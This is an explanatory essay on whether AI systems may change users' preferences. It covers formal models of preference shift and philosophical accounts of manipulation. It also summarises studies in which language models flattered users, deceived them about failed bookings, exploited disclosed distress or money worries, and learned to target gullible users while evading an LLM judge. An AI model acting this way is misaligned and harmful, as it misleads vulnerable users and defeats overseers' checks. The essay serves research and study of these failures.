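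A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the ratings of every mental state the listener could reach:

no policy π maximises E_π[Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)] for every θ in Θ

The sum covers every step of the conversation. If one policy is best by everybody's ratings, the AI can follow it. Otherwise somebody has to decide whose ratings count.

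The POMDP has a single reward r(s, a), but its designer still has to decide which of the listener's preferences that reward represents. It could be the rating the listener would give at that moment, the rating they would have given at the start, or the rating they will give when they look back. The first option seems the most natural, but it is the one that gives the wrong result in Bob's case.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

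In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. It can also do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The ratings are:

| Bob's state | AI shows conspiracy content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced | +100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him this content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the AI always to show it, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

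Suppose the AI maximises *real-time reward*, the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step in whatever state he is in. Natural Bob rates the first piece of content, and influenced Bob rates the rest.

| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Show content throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The AI scores highest by leaving Bob alone if there are only one or two steps, but by turning him into a conspiracy theorist if there are three. Each further step adds 90 points to the second plan's advantage. Plans that mix the two actions score lower. The AI accepts a worse result at first because the changed listener will give higher scores later, as with the mild joke that prepared a listener for a teasing one.

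A defender of real-time reward could argue that Bob is better off if the ratings are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument relies on two contested assumptions: that a person's wellbeing is the sum of their wellbeing at each moment, and that natural Bob's points are worth the same as influenced Bob's.

Perhaps −100 is too mild, given that natural Bob stands to lose his whole outlook. He would have to rate the first piece of content below −170 to protect himself over three steps, and below −800 to protect himself over ten. But if he can adjust his ratings to get the result he wants, influenced Bob can do the same, and neither has a reason to stop.

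An AI that maximizes real-time reward may influence a listener even when all the listener's selves would rather it didn't. In another of the paper's examples, the original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced self rates them at 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, but influencing the listener twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence earns more because the influenced self rates both options higher, as a listener might after some flattery.

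### Scoring by the initial preferences

An obvious fix is to judge the whole conversation by the preferences Bob had at the start. The AI then gains nothing by making him easier to please. If he starts in his natural state, the AI loses 100 points for every piece of conspiracy content it shows him, so it shows him none.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the same rule works against him. Every piece of content is now worth 100 points. If he loses interest and returns to his natural state, he no longer wants the content, but his new ratings don't count, so the AI draws him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again for his preferences every few months may not free him, because he will ask for more of the same while he is locked in.

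Lock-in can also happen in less dramatic cases than a conspiracy theory. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants at a time when he approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

In a variation on the cooking game *Overcooked*, the player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but would come to enjoy handling onions by doing it. A robot that scores the game by the player's initial tastes has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, because handling onions could change those tastes.

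Initial preferences can also give the AI a reason to change the listener. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it, scoring it at −10 points per step. An AI that scores outcomes by his initial preferences does best by talking him into poetry and keeping him there, however miserable he becomes.

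### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose ratings should count. Three of them differ only in the mental state that does the rating:

real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(s, a, s′)

initial reward = Σ R_θ₀(s, a, s′)

final reward = Σ R_θ_H(s, a, s′)

Here θₜ is the listener's mental state at step t, θ₀ is the state at the start and θ_H is the state at the end. The table lists all eight, with the policy each one leads to if Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out ambitious.

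| Notion | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The listener's at each moment | Influence, from three steps | Leave alone |
| Myopic | The listener's now, for the next step only | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | The listener's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how their mind develops | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Initial | The listener's at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
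| Natural shifts | Those the listener would have had without the AI | Leave alone | Influence |
| Final | The listener's at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Privileged | Those of one self the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the listener could become | Leave alone | Leave alone |

The first three rely on the listener's present judgement. The myopic version counts only the next step, which protects natural Bob from an AI that plans for later rewards. It doesn't protect Derek, and it would keep showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already liked them.

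The constrained version lets the AI please the listener only in ways that leave their mental state developing exactly as it would have without the AI. That would rule out almost anything a conversational AI could do, including telling a joke, because the listener would then know the joke.

Natural shifts is a less strict version of initial reward that lets the listener's preferences change, but only as they would have without the AI. Bob could therefore grow out of an old opinion. Derek would have stayed ambitious, so the AI still pushes him into poetry. The AI also gets no credit under this notion for helping a person develop in a way they wouldn't have managed alone, which is much of a teacher's job.

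Final reward is appealing because people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. But the AI can change the person who does the judging. If it shows Bob one piece of conspiracy content and stops, the resulting Bob rates that at +100. If it leaves him alone, natural Bob rates that at +10. An AI maximizing final reward therefore influences him even in a one-step conversation, where an AI maximizing real-time reward would have left him alone.

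Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery or air of authority may already have influenced them. The comparison is loose, since it treats reading a single answer as a change of mental state, but it suggests why such training can produce sycophancy.

With a privileged reward, the designers choose one version of the listener, and the AI serves that version's preferences throughout. This works if they choose well, but it leaves them with the original question of which version's preferences should count.

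ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, looks for agreement among all the selves. A policy qualifies only if none of them rates it below inaction:

E_π[Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)] ≥ E_inaction[Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)] for every θ in Θ

The AI picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could persuade them to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either one. With Bob, the AI must do nothing, because natural Bob considers any conspiracy content worse than inaction.

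Inaction always meets this standard, but the rule doesn't always choose it. In Taylor's case, the rule prefers both careers to inaction. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would still often recommend inaction. This practical worry is sound, because a real person could become many different people, and any one of them could veto a policy by dissenting.

None of the eight notions is safe in every example. Final reward errs most towards influence, and real-time, initial, natural-shifts and myopic reward can all lead to influence that the researchers judge undesirable. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD err towards inaction. The examples are tiny and use invented ratings, so they prove that each notion can fail but can't show how often it would fail with real people.

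A compromise between the selves isn't neutral either, because the outcome depends on how much weight each self gets. Carroll and colleagues discuss the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people facing such decisions take a weighted average of their different selves' preferences. If an AI gave Bob's two selves equal weight, showing him conspiracy content would average 0 per step and doing nothing would average −45, so the AI would show him the content. Natural Bob would need about 65% of the weight to prevent this, and Bob's two selves would also disagree about what the weights should be.

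### The same numbers for corruption and for help

Most people would side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues test that intuition with a different story that uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want a nudge.

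Many people would now side with the influenced self. The nudge might still be paternalistic, since Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace, but it doesn't look like corruption. Yet her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so any formula that uses only the ratings and the transitions must give the same policy for both. If the right policy is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no such formula can get both cases right.

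This argument shows that the DR-MDP leaves out relevant facts, but it doesn't rule out adding them. The description of Bob omits whether the conspiracy content is true, and Diana's omits whether she installed the trainer herself. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model might separate the two cases, but they doubt that designers could list every relevant fact in advance for an open-ended system such as a social network, where any post might nudge somebody towards a hobby or a political party.

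Some of the missing facts concern beliefs. If Bob's new enthusiasm depends on false claims, the AI could use the ratings he would give if he knew the truth, and his +100 would probably disappear. Kanwal and Tran allow for this by using separate variables for the listener's beliefs and preferences. This correction doesn't help with Derek, who may never make a factual mistake. It also requires the AI to know which of the listener's beliefs are false.

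### Desires that a person no longer has

Derek's story is Parfit's account of his own life in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). From age 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he would later stop wanting it. He then lost the desire, although he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. If desires count equally no matter when in life a person has them, he had a strong reason to write poems he no longer had any wish to write. He thought most people would find that hard to believe. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, has doubts about Parfit's case for the view that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about.

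Some desires lapse without raising this puzzle. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises, for example, may want to only if they still feel like it then. Other desires are meant to hold even if the person stops feeling them. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a preservation fund, then losing interest because of a new passion. He had wanted Venice saved whether or not he went on caring. Alice's request about food is of this second kind, because she made it to restrain her later self. An AI that treated every faded desire as cancelled would disregard her request in the very situation she made it for.

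Parfit considers whether people should give their future desires the same weight as their present ones, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity instead. Parfit thinks the young man should not give those future values equal weight now, for example by refusing to sign petitions that might embarrass his respectable older self. That would require him to give what he now considers worthless the same weight as what he considers justified, which Parfit calls clearly irrational.

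The young man might expect his judgment to improve over time, or to get worse. Parfit argues that if the young man can predict a particular change of view and believes it will be an improvement, he has in effect already changed his mind. As an example of judgment getting worse, Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*.

Parfit concludes that in matters of value, a person has to act on what they believe now. That advice is for people running their own lives, and it doesn't settle what an AI should do for them. Natural Bob and influenced Bob can both follow it, and they will give the AI opposite instructions. Parfit also wasn't considering an adviser who could decide which of the two Bob would become.

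Parfit's distinction between ways of losing a desire is more useful to an AI. A person who stops wanting something because they have rejected the value behind it can reasonably ignore the old desire, unless the change was a corruption. A person can also drift away from a desire, as Parfit did from poetry. Both cases could produce the same ratings before and after, so the AI would have to know how the change came about.

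### Endorsement after the fact

On one view, a change is legitimate if the person endorses it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues attribute to Paul and Sunstein a version in which a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Influenced Bob is delighted with his new outlook, so this test would allow the change. Pettigrew suggested a stricter test, in which the person must approve both before and after. That protects Bob, but it also forbids nudging Diana. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to whole policies, and both would rule out lessons that a reluctant pupil later values.

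Kanwal and Tran propose using endorsement as a constraint on the AI instead of its goal. The AI would maximise an estimate of the listener's wellbeing, using only policies that keep the listener's dissatisfaction, when they look back at the end, below a set limit. This constraint alone can't distinguish between Bob's two futures, because he would have no complaint in either. If the AI shows him conspiracy content throughout, influenced Bob wouldn't want it to have acted differently, and if it leaves him alone, natural Bob wouldn't either.

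Another of their constraints does better. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The AI must limit the total conflict between these layers over time:

Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how strongly the layers conflict over what to do, given the listener's circumstances and beliefs at that step. γ can reduce the weight of later conflict, and ε is the most conflict the designers will allow.

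This adds information that the DR-MDP's single rating leaves out, so Diana's and Bob's cases no longer look identical. If Diana cares about her health even while she wants to stay on the couch, her layers already conflict, and the nudge may reduce that conflict. If nothing in natural Bob favours conspiracy theories, the first exposure will probably create conflict.

But a thorough enough conversion would also pass this test. Once Bob's friends, identity and values have all followed his new interest, his layers no longer conflict. Somebody with lingering doubts would score worse than a complete convert, even though those doubts may be healthy. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch and report no experiments, and a designer would still have to choose how to measure the conflict and where to set ε.

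A more demanding kind of endorsement is based on what the listener would want if they were fully informed, calm and impartial. An AI at least can't secure this endorsement by influencing the listener to approve, because that approval no longer counts. But nobody has ever been fully informed, calm and impartial, so no one can check the AI's guess about what the listener would want, and in practice the listener would have to trust it.

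### Consent in advance

Consent given beforehand avoids one weakness of endorsement, because the AI can't produce it by making the change. It also explains much of the difference between Bob and Diana. Bob hasn't authorised anything, but Diana has authorised the nudge if she installed the trainer and told it to ignore her complaints.

But relying on advance consent gives authority back to an earlier self, so lock-in returns. Influenced Bob can also consent in advance, by asking the AI to restore his interest if he ever loses it. Nagel's young man could ask an AI to make sure he never becomes respectable. At 45, he might fairly object that his younger self had no right to decide that.

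Letting people withdraw their consent solves this problem for Bob but not for Alice, whose request is useless if she can cancel it the moment she wants fast food. But if she can never cancel it, the AI has locked her in. A reasonable compromise might be to have a cancellation take effect the next day, when her craving has passed. This delay works less well for a slow change of outlook like Bob's, because the AI's influence on him won't have worn off by then.

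People also consent to a change without knowing what it will be like. Ambitious Derek would gladly agree to let his assistant push him into poetry, and he accepts that it might not make him happy. If he is then miserable for a year, asking whether his agreement still binds him is much like asking whether Parfit had to go on writing poems.

### How the change came about

The remaining reply is to judge a change by whether it came about in an acceptable way, regardless of which self approves of it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral judgements shift over time, takes this approach. If people's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, the AI should follow them. If their answers changed because they didn't consider all the information in front of them, developers may want to ignore the change. If their preferences haven't formed yet, developers should keep presenting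 cases until those preferences form.

The last suggestion is awkward for an AI that influences people by talking to them, because presenting cases to people can change their answers. Kanwal and Tran point to evidence that people often construct preferences while answering a question. In a classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, though the odds were the same. An AI that keeps asking until its listener's preferences settle may have helped to shape those preferences.

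Looking at the process still has a practical advantage because nobody has to compare natural Bob's points with influenced Bob's. An outsider can read the conversation and check whether the AI lied, hid evidence or kept pressing after Bob asked it to stop. Kanwal and Tran would also model the AI's actions separately from the interface its designers built around it, so an investigator could ask whether Bob changed because of what the AI chose to show him or because of how the app presented everything.

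Honesty alone isn't enough, though. The sycophantic bot that reported only facts still led simulated listeners into false certainty by choosing which facts to report. Derek's assistant could use a fair process, encouraging him truthfully and with his full agreement, and still leave him in a life he hates. An unfair process can also have a good result, as when someone quits smoking because of a frightening story that turns out to be false. Anyone who judges influence by its process has to accept some results like these, and still has to say which ways of changing a mind are unfair.

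## What makes planned influence manipulation, and how training can produce it

A comedian who opens a joke with "It was an emotional wedding" wants the audience to form a false expectation. A physics teacher may ask which of two balls will land first because she expects her class to get it wrong and then remember the answer better. A therapist may order their questions so that a client ends up making the case for quitting smoking. All three plan around what other people will think and keep part of the plan to themselves, but few people would call any of them manipulative. We are more suspicious of a salesperson who does this, or of a chatbot that praises a user's poem to get a good rating.

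Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) contrasts manipulation with coercion and with rational persuasion, which works by giving people reasons. A wide range of influence falls between coercion and rational persuasion, and not all of it is manipulation.

### Four tests on a joke, a lesson, a sales pitch and flattery

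One proposal is that manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning. Taken literally, this covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising, since someone being guilt-tripped still thinks about what to do. If bypassing reasoning means any influence that isn't a reason, the definition includes too much, such as dressing up for a job interview or showing smokers a picture of a diseased lung. A more plausible version is that manipulation makes people worse at responding to the reasons they have. Flattery does this if a user takes the praise for an honest judgement and sends the poem to publishers. The wedding joke also creates a false belief, but the punchline corrects it a second later, before anyone acts on it.

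Another proposal is that manipulators hide what they are doing, but concealment is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Flattery usually depends on concealment, because praise means little once the user knows that the chatbot praises everyone. A joke also depends on the listener not seeing the punchline coming, yet it need not be manipulative. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone manipulates openly, and so would a companion chatbot that begged a lonely user not to log off.

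Harm doesn't determine whether influence is manipulation either. An honest sales pitch can lead to a purchase that the customer regrets, while manipulation can help its target. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may have been right to do it, though finding another way would still have been better.

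Consent best explains why the joke isn't manipulation. People who go to a comedy show have agreed to be misled for a moment, much as card players have agreed to be bluffed. In their paper on characterising manipulation, Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know they are being influenced are being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it, and coerced if they don't. Coercion seems too strong a word for what the nagging teenager does, since the parent can still say no.

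| | Does it impair reasoning? | Is the aim hidden? | Does it do harm? | Has the listener agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | Only until the punchline | The ending is, the aim isn't | Rarely | Yes, at a comedy show |
| Lesson | No, if it leads pupils to the reasons | The method may be | Rarely | Often, though school is compulsory |
| Sales pitch | If it invents or buries important facts | Usually not | If the product doesn't suit the buyer | To a pitch, but not to false claims |
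| Flattery | If the listener relies on it | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |

No single column is enough to tell which of the four cases are manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation has no strict definition, only typical features, and a case can have more or fewer of them. For an AI in conversation, a reasonable working definition is influence that works by bypassing or impairing the listener's reasoning, though applying it takes judgement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes. The reports may all be true, but you will probably overestimate the danger.

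The definition also means that a remark's wording alone doesn't show whether it is manipulative. The joke-telling machine might tell a mild joke so that the listener will enjoy the next one, as comedians do. The same joke is part of a manipulation if the machine tells it so that the listener will relax and stop checking the price of an insurance policy.

### Harm in the process and in the outcome

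*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. Manipulation therefore always involves *process harm*, even when it fails. It causes *outcome harm* only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is bad for them. A chatbot that flatters a poet does process harm even if she doesn't believe the flattery. If she believes it and gives up her job to write, there may be outcome harm too.

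Akbulut and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Before release, a developer can check a model's replies for manipulative remarks, but needs human participants to find out whether those remarks work.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. They could then act on that view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

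About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Supplements |
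|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the version told to manipulate did best | The version given only a goal did worse than the cards |
| Switched sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The version told to manipulate beat the cards and the other version |
| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | Both beat the cards | None | None |
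| Gave up or risked bonus money | None | Both beat the cards | None |

Results also differed between countries, mostly between India and the other two. A model that persuades few people about supplements in Britain could therefore persuade many people about investments in India. The supplement cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews, which may partly explain Gemini's poor result on that topic.

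Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a goal. The version told to manipulate still wasn't significantly more successful on policy.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people or made the listener doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. Gemini may also have appealed to guilt mainly when somebody was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

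The frequency of cues is therefore a poor guide to how many people a model will sway. A change of mind also doesn't show that manipulation caused it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy." Both versions of Gemini could also use ordinary arguments, and no version argued openly for its side, so the experiments can't isolate how much the manipulation added.

### How training can find the listeners who reward bad treatment

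Gemini had a goal because the researchers gave it one. Manipulation can also arise when nobody asks for it, if training rewards good reactions and some people react well to bad treatment. In an invented example, 98% of a chatbot's users approve of sensible advice with probability 0.8 and of encouragement to do something harmful with probability 0.1. The other 2% approve of sensible advice with probability 0.3 and of harmful encouragement with probability 0.9. The average approval rates are:

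sensible advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116

harmful encouragement for the 2% only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

The chatbot scores highest by telling the two groups apart. The gain is only 0.012, so a developer who watches the average would hardly notice it. Targeting requires good information about users. If the chatbot gave harmful encouragement to more than about 1.7% of the ordinary users by mistake, it would score higher by giving everyone sensible advice.

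*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce this targeting. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each of four settings, the model talked with simulated users, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, let the new version hold more conversations, and repeated the process.

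| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
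| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad treatment. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. So they made only some users "gameable" in this way and gave each user a short background. Gameable users seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

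In one comparison, the researchers gave the trained model two users who differed only in these character traits, and it treated them differently. The backgrounds made the groups easy to tell apart, but the result also held when the researchers didn't describe the gameable users as gullible. Any reliable clue would be enough to tell such users apart, and a real chatbot might find one in a user's messages or in its stored memories of earlier conversations.

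The simulated feedback is the weakest part of the experiment. Simulated users often differ from real ones, and Williams and colleagues call the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad treatment. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how large that minority is or how easily a model could recognise it.

The model was also trained on only one or two exchanges at a time. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make it noticeably more harmful. Targeted manipulation therefore didn't require a long plan, because the model only had to learn which kind of reply earned approval from which kind of user.

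### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety data to the training material: examples of good and bad replies that developers use to make models harmless. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the material. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

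Those tests were already missing the problem. Training on feedback from gameable users often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. A general test is unlikely to include the clues that trigger the behaviour, so the model responds appropriately, as it does with most users.

The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These methods often helped, but none was clearly the best.

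In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is harder to catch than a lie because a helpful travel agent might raise the same doubts.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and harmful advice settings, the manipulation was often too subtle for the judge to recognise. A better judge might catch the subtle manipulation, but the model would still learn from borderline replies as long as they got more approval than good ones.

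### What happened with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

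The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

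Before release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly "off", but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence that the model was good for them, because training had made it better at getting their approval.

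This episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can contribute to worse behaviour in a widely used product, and that ordinary tests can miss it. But it isn't evidence that GPT-4o planned to change anyone's mind, because the training OpenAI describes scored individual replies, and a model can learn from such scores to agree more without predicting how agreement will affect the listener. OpenAI doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable users, or say how much of the change came from the ratings alone.

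In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving it more weight should discourage flattery that users come to regret but, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories, could also reward a chatbot for making users easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues had raised this concern about recommender systems, where companies were considering long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait.

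*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that better isolates the effect of user feedback. The researchers trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users gave to only about 0.1% of replies. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much this prediction counted towards the reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

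| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot also learned to end conversations too early, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The joke-telling machine could likewise learn to end its shows too early if audiences clap loudest at the end.

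Saying goodbye too early exploits the feedback, but it is hardly manipulation because it doesn't depend on impairing anyone's reasoning. The warmer tone is harder to classify. It may have made conversations more pleasant, or it may have led people to think better of worse answers. Han and colleagues measured heart reactions, not beliefs, so they can't tell which. They also didn't test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently.

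Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen et al. in which training on human approval made a model better at convincing real people that its wrong answers were right. That is closer to manipulation than a premature goodbye is, though the stakes were low and the model wasn't targeting particular people.

### Using what a customer reveals

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots exploit what people say about themselves. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund every time. When the airline's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

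The researchers ran 540 such scenarios on 15 models. They first recorded which option each model preferred and then told it to promote the other one. Each customer also had a counterpart who said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." This made it possible to separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship:

targeting = (rise in exploitation of vulnerable customers) − (rise in exploitation of their counterparts)

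"Exploitation" here means using what the customer disclosed as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option, decide at once or stop asking others. For example, telling a worried customer that buying the laptop now will calm her nerves would be exploitation, while telling her about its good reviews would be salesmanship. Each rise is the difference between replies with the hidden goal and replies without it.

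Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the company's option and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. Across nine open models, an openly worded instruction produced a targeting effect of 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. The effects rose to 11.6 and 15.8 when the instructions also offered points for success and told the model to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. Because the instructions added both at once, the increase can't be attributed to reasoning about the customer's mind alone.

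Not every vulnerability had this effect. The open models exploited customers slightly less when the customers said they didn't understand the subject than when they said they did. Targeting also doesn't consistently increase with newer models. The newest Gemini model had effects of about 20 points for both distress and money worries, while GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

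The experiment shows that many current models will exploit a weakness without being told to when they have something to sell. It doesn't show that training on feedback produces targeting, because a company gave the models their goal. The customers were invented and sent only one message each, so Jiang and colleagues couldn't measure whether anyone would have taken the voucher. But they cite an experiment by Sabour et al. in which an AI adviser's hidden objective multiplied people's odds of choosing a worse option by five to eight, though people still rated the adviser as helpful.

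### Is intention necessary?

Some definitions of manipulation require intention, which would exclude a chatbot that flatters people only because training rewarded flattery. Carroll and colleagues describe one set of conditions for intention, from the researcher Hal Ashton, that a machine could meet. A machine intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. PUMA, which predicts a client's response before choosing a remark, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o does not establish that the model foresaw the effects of its replies.

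Williams and colleagues found it hard to infer a model's intentions from its written reasoning. When they let a trained model reason before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It also often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. But this reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. The researchers compare it to people making excuses for what they already want to do.

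Another test is to block one route to a result and see whether the system finds another. In the booking experiment, the model turned to discouraging users from travelling when the judge removed its lies. Training produced this change, and the finished model may simply have repeated what had earned approval, even though the change looks like the persistence of someone with a goal.

People can manipulate others without fully intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how you get them to do it is enough for manipulation. Michael Klenk similarly focuses on carelessness about whether an influence gives people good reasons. A system trained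 to win approval by any method that works fits this description, and its designers can be careless in the same way.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the UK. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI's intention could be inferred from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or effects that somebody should have foreseen. After the GPT-4o episode, a developer that trains a model on users' ratings would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the model flattering users.

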